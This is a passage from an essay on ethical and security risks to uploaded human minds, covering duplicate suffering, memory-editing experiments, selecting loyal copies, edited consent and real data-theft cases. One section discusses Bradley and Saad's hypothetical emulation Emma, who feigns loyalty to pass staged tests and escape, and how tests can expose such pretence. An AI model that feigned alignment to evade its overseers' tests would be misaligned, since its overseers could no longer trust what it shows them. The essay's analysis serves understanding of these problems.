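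Hardware speed is not the only thing that affects how long an experience seems. In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen notes that some minutes feel much longer than others and asks whether felt length matters for welfare. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* treats the question as unsettled. If felt length does matter, a host who could edit an emulation's sense of time so that a minute seemed like an hour would add suffering without adding hardware.

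### Identical copies

If a host runs the same hour of the surgeon's torture on a thousand machines, starting each run from the same saved state and giving it the same input, the runs will be identical in every neuron. People disagree about whether he has caused a thousand hours of pain or one.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that when a conscious brain exists twice, there are two streams of experience, even if nobody could tell them apart. A thousand copies would therefore have a thousand streams. He calls this thesis Duplication and the opposite thesis, that there is only one stream, Unification. Neither thesis settles whether there are one or two persons.

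Bostrom's simplest argument against Unification is ethical. If Unification were true, concern about pain would give nobody a reason to avoid copying a brain in agony. Torturing a man would add no pain if an exact copy of his resulting brain state already existed somewhere else, which Bostrom finds very hard to believe.

He points out that the universe may well be infinite, in which case chance would produce every possible brain state somewhere. On Unification, every possible pain would already exist, so nobody could cause a new one. In a mailing-list discussion of the paper, a commenter named Bruno (2008) dismissed this as wishful thinking. He thought ethics could survive in such a universe because some experiences would still be rarer than others.

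Bostrom has another argument against Unification, which doesn't depend on wanting ethics to survive. Astronomers have measured the background radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure 3.1 by mistake. We trust our reading because, if the true value is 2.7, far more observers will get 2.7 than 3.1. But if identical experiences merge into one, as Unification holds, the two readings occur equally often, and we can't learn the true value from our measurement. Since we do seem to learn from measurements, Bostrom takes this as a reason to reject Unification.

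Bostrom found only one defender of Unification in print, Arnold Zuboff, who imagined two identical brains on an operating table. A surgeon swaps small pieces between them until all the matter has changed places. Zuboff seems to argue that neither person moves at any step, yet each ends up on the other side, so each must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom answers that there could just as well be two identical streams of experience throughout, wherever the matter goes.

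His view raises the question of when one mind becomes two. He imagines slicing every wire of a computer that runs a mind lengthwise. As long as current could still cross the cut if one half were blocked, there is one computer. Once insulation separates the halves, each would respond to its own inputs, so there are two minds, even if the inputs never differ. He also thinks intermediate cases, such as an unreliable insulator, can produce a fractional number of experiences.

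On Bostrom's view, an ordinary hosting company that runs an uploaded customer on two independent machines, in case one fails, doubles the amount of experience she has, including any pain. If the two machines instead combine their results after every elementary operation, only one mind is running.

### The view that repetition adds little

Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, is more sympathetic to the idea that repetition adds nothing. He asks us to choose between emulating N different young people who are dying and emulating one of them, Alice, N times. Each emulated life would be good and run in complete isolation. If the values of the lives simply add up, we should choose Alice, because one scan costs less than N scans.

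Kent thinks many people will resist that conclusion. Some will say that running Alice's life again adds no value at all (replication futility), and others that it adds some value, but less than a new person's life would (replication inferiority). He himself finds it hard to escape the feeling that a billion identical Alices are worth less than a billion different people. He also notes that if consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, the number of machines doing the processing might not matter. Even defining a separate machine is hard, since one can imagine any wire as two parallel wires. One answer is Bostrom's test of whether the halves could respond differently.

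Kent writes about good lives, and his reasons transfer poorly to torture. He thinks a universe of identical Alices would be less interesting, but people don't object to torture because it is repetitive. He also thinks it would be unfair to give Alice N lives and everyone else none. If a host tortured Alice N times and left everyone else alone, the same concern for fairness would make the repetition seem worse. Someone could therefore consistently hold that a second copy of a happy life adds little value, but a second copy of an agonizing experience is as bad as the original.

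If we do apply these views to pain, they give very different totals for a thousand one-hour runs:

| View | 1,000 identical runs | 1,000 runs that diverge |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Unification | 1 hour | Almost 1,000 hours if they diverge early, since only the identical stretch counts once |
| Replication futility | 1 hour | Little more than 1 hour if the differences are slight, up to 1,000 if they are large |
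| Replication inferiority | Between 1 and 1,000 hours | Closer to 1,000 hours the more the runs differ |

If one pixel the surgeon sees is a slightly different shade in each run from the start, the runs no longer contain identical experiences, and under Unification the total rises from one hour to a thousand. Kent argues that differences this small can't change the value of a life much, so anyone who accepts replication futility for identical lives should also discount nearly identical ones.

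He leaves open how to measure similarity, and for a forked mind the answer depends heavily on which experiences are compared. The 500 instances of the security chief each face a different interrogator for an hour. If we compare their whole lives, they differ in one hour out of forty-odd years, and 500 interrogations are hardly worse than one. If we compare only the hours since the fork, they have had 500 different experiences. A defender of replication futility has good reason to prefer the second comparison, because under the first a torturer could try every method he knew on successive instances and do hardly more wrong than by torturing one.

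The dispute over identical copies matters little in most practical cases, because most abusers would make their copies diverge. An interrogator learns nothing from repeating an identical session, and an employer has no use for a thousand identical reviews of the same contract. The dispute matters most for mirrored machines, replayed recordings, and people who simply want a large number of copies, such as an extortionist who threatens to torture a million of them.

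Someone unsure which view is right might weigh them by probability. If she gives Duplication and Unification a 50% chance each, a thousand identical hours of suffering count on average as about 500. Only very strong doubt that duplicates count separately could make a large number of them unimportant.

### Minds that could suffer more than we can

Shulman and Bostrom argue that some digital minds could gain much more well-being from a given amount of resources than any human. They call such a mind a super-beneficiary, and use "super-patient" for one whose interests count for more because it has a higher moral status. Large numbers, cheap upkeep, speed and a wider range of feeling would all help make digital minds super-beneficiaries.

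Their argument about feeling comes from evolution. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose every chance to reproduce, and no meal or mating adds as much to its reproductive success in the same time. Evolution would therefore have favored making the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Engineers could build minds without that imbalance, and those minds might feel bliss or misery more intense than any human brain can produce.

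None of this applies to an unedited emulation, which can feel only what the original brain could. A host could still remove some of the limits on the emulated person's suffering. People in great pain may faint, go numb or die, but a host who controls her simulated body could prevent all three. He could also rewind her to a point before she had got used to the suffering. To go beyond the human range, he would have to edit her brain successfully, which is much harder than copying it.

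Human emulations may not produce the most suffering per unit of hardware. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of the cortex processes detailed vision, which seems to have little to do with how aware a person is. A mind designed to suffer might produce more. They think any policy that most people could agree on would limit the "ultra-efficient production of disvalue", even if humans had to make some sacrifices, since humanity can thrive without it.

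A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate how much one mind counts with how many minds there are. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but then count the number of digital minds as one way to create super-beneficiaries. The objection is a good one, because someone can deny that any mind's pain counts for more than a person's and still think that torturing a million copies is much worse than torturing one, which is all that the worry about uploads requires.

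### Giving suffering extra weight

Suppose a company stores scans of a million people. It revives 999,990 of them, who each enjoy 100 good years, but a thief steals the other ten scans and tortures each person for 1,000 subjective years. The revived customers together have about 10,000 good years for every year of torture.

Althaus and Gloor say that how we judge such a case depends on our exchange rate, the amount of happiness we think can make up for a given amount of suffering. Someone who would accept a day of torture for 10,000 good days, or about 27 years, might think the company worth having. But if the thief runs 1,000 instances of each victim, all with different experiences, the ratio falls to ten good days for each day of torture, and most people would probably refuse. Classical utilitarians, who give equally intense happiness and suffering equal weight, might still accept. Defenders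 of individual rights could object at any ratio, because the people who gain are not the people who suffer.

Sotala and Gloor describe four views that give suffering more weight than happiness. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so they would help a tortured copy before anyone else. Critics reply that this gives a benefit more moral value than it has for the person who receives it.

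On another view, we have strong reasons to help people who exist but no reason to create happy ones, so possible happy emulations can't outweigh tortured ones. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, whom Sotala and Gloor cite, thinks it is remarkably difficult to turn this view into an acceptable theory. Shulman and Bostrom add that its strict form gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. A weaker form, which accepts that creating miserable lives is bad, avoids that problem and still implies that the thief acts wrongly.

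A more radical view is that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. The usual objection is that a pain slightly milder than torture seems worse than the torture if it lasts a hundred times as long. Repeating this step, with each pain slightly milder and a hundred times longer than the last, leads to a very long mild headache that is supposedly worse than torture. Someone who holds the radical view and rejects that conclusion has to draw a line between two pains that feel almost the same. She also has to prefer an empty future to any future with even one torture victim.

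Epicureans and many Buddhists have held that happiness is the absence of suffering. On this view, creating happy emulations would achieve nothing in itself, and a lifeless universe would be as good as the happiest possible one, which most people find very hard to accept.

These disagreements matter most when protecting people from one danger exposes them to another. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, Knutsson (2025) gives this as a reason to consider such dangers together. A stored scan protects its owner from permanent death but can be stolen, and some people therefore conclude that they should have their own brains destroyed. For policy, Sotala and Gloor suggest looking first for measures that reduce either the risk of extinction or the risk of vast suffering without raising the other, since people with very different values could support them.

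### How sure each step is

Anyone who argues that stolen or enslaved uploads could amount to an s-risk has to show that emulations would be conscious, that hosts could abuse them, and that the abuse would be common or vast.

Functionalists and critics such as Mandelbaum disagree about whether emulations would be conscious, and Kent thinks nobody has firm facts that could settle the question. But the case for consciousness is stronger for an emulation than for most software. For example, some philosophers think suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, and a faithful copy of a human brain would have whatever kind humans have.

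The claim that hosts could abuse emulations is by far the most certain of the three, because hosts control the emulation's file unless some technical protection prevents it.

The evidence that abuse would be common or vast is weak and points both ways. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites factory farming as a smaller precedent, which shows that people tolerate enormous suffering when it makes something cheap. But an emulation could argue for better treatment, which a chicken can't do. Sotala and Gloor also report Carl Shulman's argument that happiness is likely to outweigh suffering in the long run, because if civilisations spend resources on producing pleasure or pain as efficiently as possible, even a slight preference for kindness will lead to more pleasure than pain. Even if he is right, there could still be an astronomical amount of suffering, and Sotala and Gloor think that the possibility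 of producing pain so efficiently, for instance for extortion, makes this more likely.

Althaus and Gloor reply to such doubts that an s-risk could come about in many ways, so at least one may be fairly likely even if each is improbable. Twenty independent scenarios with a 2% chance each would give a 33% chance that at least one happens. But the upload scenarios are not independent, because they all require very large numbers of conscious emulations to exist. If the chance of that is 5%, then the chance of any of these scenarios, whether forced labor, sadism or extortion of uploads, is at most 5%, however many variations one lists.

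Other s-risks don't depend on uploads. Sotala and Gloor think a superintelligent AI might build worker programs that feel pain, if pain were the simplest way to control them. Baumann warns that people tend to treat the scenarios they can picture most easily as typical. He suspects that all the examples anyone can now describe may together make up only a small part of the danger.

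## Experiments on editing memories and motives

A host who can copy, start and rewind an emulated person would have far more power over her if he could also change what she remembers or wants. An owner could remove her wish to leave, and an interrogator could make her trust him. Nobody has edited a human mind like this, but neuroscientists have given mice unfounded fears, turned a bad memory into a good one, and switched a rat's fear off and on. These experiments give some idea of how much a host would need to know about a brain to change it on purpose.

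### Memories in mice and rats

Most of this work depends on marking the neurons that take part in one memory. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) describes the method. Researchers use mice whose neurons switch on a certain gene after being active, and inject a virus carrying the gene for a light-sensitive channel into one part of the brain. Active neurons there then build the channel, unless the mouse is eating doxycycline, a drug that blocks the process. The researchers take the drug out of the food, let the mouse have one experience, and put the drug back. Blue light from an optical fibre can then make the neurons that were active during that experience fire, while most of their neighbours do not.

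Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, made mice afraid of a harmless box. While the mice explored box A, the researchers marked the active neurons with a light-sensitive channel. These neurons were in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, a brain region needed for memory of places and events. The next day the researchers put the mice in box B and shocked their feet while using light to reactivate the neurons from box A. Back in box A, where nothing bad had happened to them, the mice froze in fear. They didn't freeze in a third box, C. The first test compared eight mice with six controls that had no light-sensitive channel. A second, with 11 mice and control groups of 12 and 9, gave the same result.

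When the researchers switched on the light in a fourth box, the mice froze only about 25% of the time. Their false fear of A and real fear of B were both weaker than the fear that ordinary conditioning produces. The method didn't work in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, where the groups of neurons that responded to two different boxes overlapped by about 30%, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus. Ramirez and colleagues suspect that CA1 stores a memory partly in the timing of its activity, which a steady train of light pulses can't reproduce.

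The same laboratory then reversed the feeling attached to a memory. Redondo, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram*, marked the neurons that were active while male mice received four foot shocks. Two days later, the mice avoided the end of a box where light reactivated those neurons. They then spent 12 minutes with two females while the light reactivated the same neurons, and two days after that they preferred the end with the light. The switch also worked from reward to fear. When the fear-to-reward mice returned to the place where they had received the shocks, they froze less than controls and spent more time sniffing around.

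When the researchers marked neurons in the amygdala, a region involved in both fear and reward, the switch failed and the mice kept their original fear. Redondo and colleagues concluded that each amygdala cell probably drives either fear or reward permanently, while the hippocampal cells record the place and can connect to either kind. A host who wanted to change how someone felt about a person or place would therefore probably have to change the connection between the memory and the feeling.

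In *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP* (2014), Nabavi, Fox and colleagues taught rats to press a lever for a reward, then paired foot shocks with flashes of light that stimulated nerve fibres running from hearing areas to the amygdala. Afterwards the flashes alone made the rats stop pressing. Fifteen minutes of light pulses at one per second weakened the fibres' connections to the amygdala, and by the next day the rats ignored the flashes. Five bursts at 100 pulses per second strengthened the connections and brought the fear back. The researchers switched the fear off and on a second time in the same 12 rats.

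The strengthening bursts had no effect on rats that had never received the paired shocks, so the bursts could restore a memory but not create one. They also didn't bring back a fear that rats had lost after being repeatedly exposed to the signal without a shock.

Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Memory formation in the absence of experience*, created a memory in mice using only stimulation. In place of an odor, they stimulated one small cluster of cells in the smell system, and in place of a reward or punishment, they stimulated pathways that signal one or the other. The Scientist's *How manipulating rodent memories can elucidate neurological function* describes the test, in a box with a different smell at each end. A mouse heads for the orange-like smell of acetophenone because it remembers something good about it, although it has never smelled acetophenone. The memory formed only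 when the two kinds of stimulation were given together, and recalling it required the amygdala, as recalling a real memory does. The researchers could do this because they already knew which cells to stimulate for the odor and which pathways signal reward.

Some memories also seem to survive being forgotten. Drugs that block protein production can make animals forget a fear, but *How Fear Memory is Updated*, a 2025 review, reports that activating the marked neurons brings it back. According to *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a 2026 review, stimulation has also recovered memories from infancy that adult mice had lost. If human memory works the same way, an emulation's file would contain memories she could no longer recall, and an interrogator might recover them by activating the right neurons.

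More recent work goes beyond simple fear and reward. Julian, Kaminsky and colleagues (2026), in the July preprint *Hippocampal engrams configure prefrontal context representations to guide flexible decisions*, trained mice on a task in which the right rule depended on the context. Reactivating the neurons marked in one context made the mice apply that context's rule, whatever movement the rule called for. Changing which rule a mouse applies is still a long way from changing a belief or a value, but it is closer than making a mouse freeze in fear.

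### Mood and taste in people

The evidence from people is patchier, because surgeons put electrodes into a brain only to treat an illness. Wilder Penfield stimulated the brains of epilepsy patients during operations. Ramirez and colleagues report that 8% of them vividly recalled some event from their lives when he stimulated parts of the temporal lobe, but he couldn't choose which event.

Deep brain stimulation, which delivers current through implanted electrodes, is now a standard treatment for Parkinson's disease. It sometimes changes mood within seconds. In 1999 Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues described a 65-year-old woman who wept and said she no longer wanted to live when they stimulated one spot in her brain. She recovered less than 90 seconds after they stopped. Mariska Mantione and colleagues reported in 2014 that a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder developed a passion for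 Johnny Cash after they implanted electrodes. When the batteries ran down, he went back to the music he had liked before.

Albert Leentjens and colleagues published a third case in 2004. Stimulation relieved a 62-year-old man's Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and without it he was bedridden. His doctors turned the stimulator off, judged him competent to decide, and asked which state he preferred. He chose stimulation, which meant living in a psychiatric hospital.

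None of these doctors set out to change what their patients enjoyed or wanted to live for, and nobody could have predicted a patient's new taste for Johnny Cash. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues argued in 2018 that claims about personality change after stimulation rest on very few first-hand studies, so these cases are poor evidence of how often such changes occur. They do show that electrical stimulation in the right place can change a person's wishes, and that the person may then act on the new wishes without feeling any outside pressure.

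### Switching neurons in a model fly

A host could stimulate an emulation's neurons without a virus or an optical fibre. Shiu's group could switch any neuron in its model of the fruit fly's brain on or off by changing a few numbers. The group stimulated the sugar-sensing cells, silenced other neurons to find which ones the feeding response depended on, and activated neurons one at a time to find which could make the fly extend its proboscis without sugar. About nine in ten of the predictions it compared with experiments on living flies were right.

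The predictions covered feeding and antenna cleaning, where only a few steps separate the sense organ from the muscle. The model's neurons stay silent until something stimulates them, so it can't predict what happens when a constantly active neuron goes quiet, and it doesn't learn. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues gave a model the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion. Its activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Both results suggest that wiring alone can reveal what some neurons do, but neither model has anything like a motive that someone could edit.

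### From fear to loyalty

The mouse experiments linked one place or smell to one feeling. A woman's loyalty to her husband rests on thousands of memories, on what she believes he would do for her, and on promises and habits. If a host reversed the feeling attached to her memory of their wedding, the rest would remain and might restore the original feeling. But she might also explain the change to herself. In the 1930s the psychologist Frederic Bartlett told people a slightly inconsistent fable, and Ramirez and colleagues note that many of them unknowingly made it more logical when they recalled it. The edited woman might similarly find reasons why she had never really loved her husband.

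An emulation would remove many practical obstacles that neuroscientists face with mice. A host could identify the neurons behind a memory by recording which ones fired while the emulated person talked about it. He could change cells anywhere in the brain at once, and undo a mistake by restoring a saved state. He could also ask her what had changed. Mice can't report what they remember, and *Role of Immediate-Early Genes in Synaptic Plasticity and Neuronal Ensembles* notes that researchers still don't know whether artificial activation retrieves the same content as natural recall.

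The host would still have to know which change produces which loyalty. People will probably keep seeking this knowledge for good reasons. According to The Scientist's *Light-Activated Memory Switch*, changing the feeling attached to a memory is a goal in treating phobias and post-traumatic stress, though using light to do this to people's memories may be a long way off.

The animal results make it fairly plausible that a host could attach panic to a place, a face or a particular act, such as looking for a way out. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a similar case in which a company gives Emma, an emulation it has built for sale, a strong aversion to copying herself and to reflecting on her own values. The experiments offer much less support for the idea that a host could make someone devoted to him by editing their brain.

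### Searching without understanding

A host might be able to make an upload obedient without understanding the brain. He could alter copies at random, test each one, keep the most obedient, and repeat the process with those. Animal breeders have long worked this way. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, choosing only the tamest in each generation, without needing to know which genes or brain circuits made them tame. According to his colleague Lyudmila Trut, 18% of the pups in the tenth generation whimpered for human attention and licked their handlers like dogs, and 35% did by the twentieth.

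A generation of foxes takes a year, and an altered copy takes only as long as the test. Suppose one random change in 10,000 makes an emulation slightly more obedient without harming her work, and each test takes an hour. The host would need about a million tests to accumulate 100 useful changes. That is 114 subjective years, or six weeks at 1,000 times normal speed. He would also have created and deleted 999,900 copies that he didn't want, many of them confused or in distress. (Breeding has one advantage that this method lacks, since mating combines useful traits from different animals.)

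Bradley and Saad's story illustrates the scale such experiments could reach. Their company, OpenMind, runs Emma for several million subjective years before she can think coherently, then for another 10 million, in just under two calendar years, to correct her goals. Finally, it runs large numbers of copies together for about 10 billion subjective years to see whether they conspire. That is more time than everyone now alive collectively lives through in a year. Bradley and Saad don't claim that this case is typical.

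The host can select only for what his tests measure. Suppose one altered copy in 100 is loyal, and each staged temptation exposes 95% of the disloyal ones. Only about 17% of the copies that pass one test are loyal, but almost 99% of those that pass three independent tests are. But if one copy in 100 is disloyal and pretends well enough to pass every time, no number of tests will raise the loyal share above about half. Emma could pretend this way, since acting loyal is her best chance of getting out. OpenMind responds by making her believe she has already escaped and watching what she does. It could also leave her permanently unsure whether she is still being tested. A disloyal copy who never dares to act is nearly as useful to the company as a loyal one, though she may be much unhappier.

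Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how selection could produce extreme loyalty without editing anyone's mind. He imagines groups of copies of one emulation whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group, as worker bees do for the hive. Such a group could replace tired members without resistance, trust its members with secrets, and restore a saved state to keep their loyalties from drifting. A founder could test copies of many candidates in staged situations and then multiply only the most loyal. Because one suitable person is enough, extreme loyalty could spread through an economy even if it were very rare among humans.

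The members would be loyal to the group, but not necessarily to whoever ran its hardware. A company could choose a founder who was already devoted to it, and would have good reason to if it wanted docile workers. A thief with a single stolen scan would not have that choice. He could only give copies of the same woman different experiences until one of them became loyal to him.

Hanson also relies on selection, but he doubts that editing would add much. In *The Age of Em* he assumes that emulations will arrive while the brain is still mostly a mystery. Hosts would find some useful adjustments by trial and error, but the gains would soon run out. His rough figures of 1,000 people and 1,000 adjustments give a million combinations. If loyalty follows a bell curve, the most loyal of 1,000 candidates should be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the most loyal of a million about 4.9.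 Searching a thousand times as many candidates would therefore put the best one only about 50% further above average.

That arithmetic covers one round of selection, but Belyaev changed his foxes by repeating it. Hanson's assumption is also most plausible in the first years of the technology. Researchers could observe every cell of an emulation and repeat any experiment from the same starting point. If they learned quickly, they could soon make much larger changes than Hanson expects.

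### Consent from an edited mind

Suppose a host succeeds in editing an uploaded surgeon's motives so that she wants to work for him without pay. If he asks whether she minds, she sincerely tells him that she has never been happier.

Alfred Mele discusses a similar case in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann, a philosopher, works extremely hard because she values her work above everything else. Her colleague Beth has other interests, so the dean hires brainwashers who secretly give Beth Ann's values. Beth now works just as hard and is just as content. Mele thinks Ann governs her own life and Beth doesn't, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to weigh and revise her values. Harry Frankfurt held that it doesn't matter how people acquired their desires, as long as they identify with them. On his view, the surgeon's contentment is as much her own as anyone's.

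Derk Pereboom's four cases challenge Mele's answer. In the first, neuroscientists control a man called Plum from moment to moment so that he reasons selfishly and commits a murder. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, a strict upbringing made him reason that way, and in the fourth he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between each case and the next, and concludes that Plum isn't responsible in any of them. A host could borrow the argument to claim that if editing makes the surgeon's consent worthless, then upbringing makes everyone's consent worthless too.

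Philosophers who reject Pereboom's conclusion either accept that Plum is responsible even in the first case or look for a difference between the cases. Either way, the host's version has a separate weakness, because he produced her agreement in order to use it as his permission. A man who drugs someone into signing a contract can't rely on the signature, even if she is still enjoying the drug when the court hears the case.

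Bradley and Saad reach a similar conclusion about Emma, their clear example in a wider argument about making AI systems safe. A company called OpenMind builds her from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Whenever she makes the wrong choice, it erases her memory and adjusts her, until its values feel like her own. Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this treatment, including brainwashing, deception, confinement and exploitation. Her eventual consent can't excuse the process that produced it, because she had to go through that process before she could consent. Nor is it informed, since the company has to keep deceiving her about whether she is in a test.

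One reply is that a being made to want its work suffers no wrong. The philosopher Steve Petersen imagines a "Person-o-matic", a machine that makes artificial people to order, and argues that it could permissibly make people whose deepest desire is to serve us. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument that joyfully dives into the sun to collect data, but they think it would be wrong to build one for a trivial mission, because the probe would lack self-respect. Bradley and Saad answer that nobody could write Emma's values into her from the start, so making her a willing servant would take years of manipulation. They add that she should be free to reflect on her values, and that if she came to reject them, this defense would no longer apply.

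OpenMind could also argue that Emma's life is good overall, or that a less scrupulous competitor would treat emulations worse. Bradley and Saad reply that doing someone a favour doesn't entitle you to punch them, and that pleasure for the final Emma does nothing for the earlier copies the company deleted. If every company used the excuse about competitors, together they would create the race each was afraid of. Doubt about whether Emma feels anything doesn't settle the matter either, because even a 1% chance that she has humanlike interests would put an enormous number of lives at risk.

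The case against editing a scanned person is even stronger. Petersen's servants never wanted anything but to serve, whereas the surgeon did, and the host has to remove what she cared about. Unlike Emma, she also has an earlier self who can answer for her. Someone could start a copy saved before the edit, tell her what the edit would do, and ask whether she agrees, just as Leentjens's team turned off the stimulator before asking their patient to choose. She might agree to lose a phobia, but she would probably refuse to lose her husband. The host can't do the asking, because he could rewind her until she said yes.

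George Dvorsky proposed in Gizmodo that emulations should have a right not to have their source code manipulated against their will. To protect the surgeon, that right would have to refer to her will before the edit. Someone other than the host would also have to hold an unedited copy of her that could express that will, and that person could then run her too.

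## What real computer attacks show about stored scans and running minds

An unedited copy of the surgeon protects her only if whoever stores it can keep it from thieves. Nobody has stolen an uploaded mind, since none exists. (A 2026 story on the forum LessWrong about a leaked upload is fiction, although an aggregator presented it as news.) But thieves have stolen therapy notes and genetic data, which resemble a scan because their owner can't recall them or replace them as she could a stolen password.

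A scan loses some of its value with age, as the surgeon's passwords and eventually her medical knowledge go out of date. But a copy started thirty years later would be as afraid of pain as she was on the day of the scan, and her children would still recognise her voice. The scan could therefore be used for extortion or torture long after the secrets in it had become useless.

### Where an upload is exposed

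*Privacy, Security and Trust in the Internet of Neurons* (2018), a paper about connecting brains to computer networks, raises the questions of who the attacker is, whether he is an insider or an outsider, and where he is. It also notes that an attacker may be able to tamper with some channels and devices but not others. For an uploaded mind, the answers to these questions change over its life.

| Stage | Possible attackers | What the person loses |
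|---|---|---|
| Scanning laboratory | A dishonest technician, a burglar, a state that demands the data | Control of the first copy, perhaps after her death |
| Storage and backups | A network intruder, an employee with access, a state | A complete earlier self, with nothing missing from the original |
| Transfer | Someone who intercepts the file, or the old host if it keeps a copy | Her most recent state |
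| Host | The company, another customer on the same machine, a state | Privacy of thought and control over her own running |
| Virtual reality inputs | The host, or an intruder in the software that supplies her senses | Reliable contact with the world, and protection from pain |
| Retirement archive | The buyer of a bankrupt firm, or a thief decades later | Saved selves that nobody is watching |

The raw images from a brain scan would take tens of thousands of years to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second line, so a thief in the scanning laboratory would do better to wait for the finished model. A laboratory technician could also alter the model before anyone first ran it, and nobody could then compare it with an earlier version, because scanning would have destroyed the brain.

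*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security in devices that connect to the brain, notes that developers of new technologies have tended to neglect security until serious harm forced them to change. Repeating this with uploading would be bad, because later security improvements would not help early customers whose files had already leaked.

Stored scans are at risk mainly because they are kept for so long. Suppose each company that holds a scan has a 1% chance per year of losing a copy to a thief. Over 50 years, a scan held by one company has a 39% chance of being stolen, and a scan held by three has a 78% chance.

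If the companies do their job, an eavesdropper on a transfer gets only an encrypted file, though he can keep it in case someone later breaks the encryption. At the host, encryption may not help at all, because the computer has to work on her data. Cloud servers usually decrypt data to process it, according to Peter Eckersley, then chief computer scientist of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015). Her own encryption wouldn't protect her either. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) describes how anyone with physical possession of the computer could pause the simulation, send some of its data through a different circuit, and feed false data back in. If she encrypted her diary inside her virtual house, the host could read the words before the encryption ran. Protected hardware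 is an attempt to take this power away from the host.

A state can get data from a host without breaking in. Eckersley described national security letters, which the FBI uses to make companies hand over information while forbidding them to tell anyone. These letters cover customer records, not the contents of messages, but a similar order for stored minds would make an honest host help copy a person and keep it secret from them.

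An intruder who controlled only the surgeon's virtual reality inputs could impersonate her husband, fill her vision with glare or make her feel pain throughout her body, even though he couldn't read her memories or copy her file.

### Patients extorted one by one

Vastaamo, a private company, ran psychotherapy centres across Finland. In November 2018 an intruder copied its patient database, which the company had left reachable from the internet with hardly any protection. The therapists' notes in it weren't encrypted. Nearly two years later, someone demanded 40 bitcoins from the company, then worth about €450,000.

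Vastaamo didn't pay, and in October 2020 the extortionist began publishing the records of 100 patients a day on a hidden website. He then wrote to the patients and demanded €200 within 24 hours, or €500 if they took longer, to keep their notes private. The database covered about 33,000 people, and more than 20,000 of them went to the police.

The extortionist also published the entire database, apparently by mistake, together with files from his own computer that helped investigators identify him. In 2024 a Finnish district court convicted Aleksanteri Kivimäki of more than 20,000 attempted extortions and 20 completed ones, and sentenced him to six years and three months in prison. He denied the charges and appealed. Vastaamo had gone bankrupt in 2021.

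If about 20 patients paid, roughly one in a thousand gave in, and the extortionist collected at most €10,000. By the break-even formula for threats, a €200 demand with that response rate is still profitable if punishing each person who refuses costs less than about 20 cents, and posting a text file costs less than that. Many patients also had good reason to refuse because he had already published their notes, so an extortionist who avoided that mistake might have collected more.

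The Vastaamo case shows how a thief can move from threatening a company to threatening its customers. When Vastaamo's managers refused to pay, the thief demanded money from the patients. A company that stored uploaded minds might also refuse a ransom for good reasons, perhaps because the law required it to, and the thief could then demand money from thousands of families.

### Genetic data, stolen and then sold

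In 2023 an attacker broke into about 14,000 accounts at 23andMe, an American company that sold home DNA tests. He used passwords stolen from other websites, which worked because some customers had reused them. He entered only about one in a thousand of the company's accounts, but customers could see the profiles of their genetic relatives. Through this feature he copied information about 6.9 million people, almost 500 for every account he entered.

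The attack lasted about five months. 23andMe discovered it in October, after someone advertised the data online. The advertisements singled out customers with Ashkenazi Jewish and Chinese ancestry. Most victims had information such as names, birth years and ancestry estimates stolen, but not their full genetic data. The company agreed to pay $30 million to settle lawsuits, and Britain's data protection regulator fined it £2.31 million.

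Most of the victims had done nothing careless with their passwords. An uploaded person would be similarly exposed to the mistakes of her relatives and anyone else who knew her well, because a stolen emulation of her brother could tell a thief everything he remembered about her. The advertisements also suggest how thieves might sell stolen minds. Just by sorting the files, a seller could offer scans of a group's members to someone who hated that group.

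In March 2025, 23andMe filed for bankruptcy. Its most valuable asset was the data of about 15 million customers. The drug company Regeneron bid $256 million, but TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had set up, won with $305 million, or about $20 per customer. More than two dozen states sued to stop any sale without customers' explicit consent. By June, 1.9 million customers had asked the company to delete their data. A judge approved the sale that month, after TTAM promised to follow the existing privacy policy and honor deletion requests.

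The sale ended fairly well for the customers, since the buyer was a nonprofit run by the person many of them had originally trusted with their data. They could also read the news and ask for deletion before it went through. A person in a retirement archive could do neither, because she wouldn't be running. She would have agreed to the terms of a company that no longer existed, and the new owner could start her without breaking into anything. Gizmodo reported that Sandberg saw ownership of brain scans as a possible source of disputes. A bankruptcy would force a court to settle such a dispute quickly, with creditors waiting for their money.

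### An attack from the machine next door

Cloud companies usually rent one physical server to several customers at once. Each customer gets a virtual machine, a program that behaves like a separate computer, and the processor is supposed to keep these machines apart. In Root (2025), *Virtual-machine escape*, the security company Kaspersky described VMScape, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich used to break through that separation.

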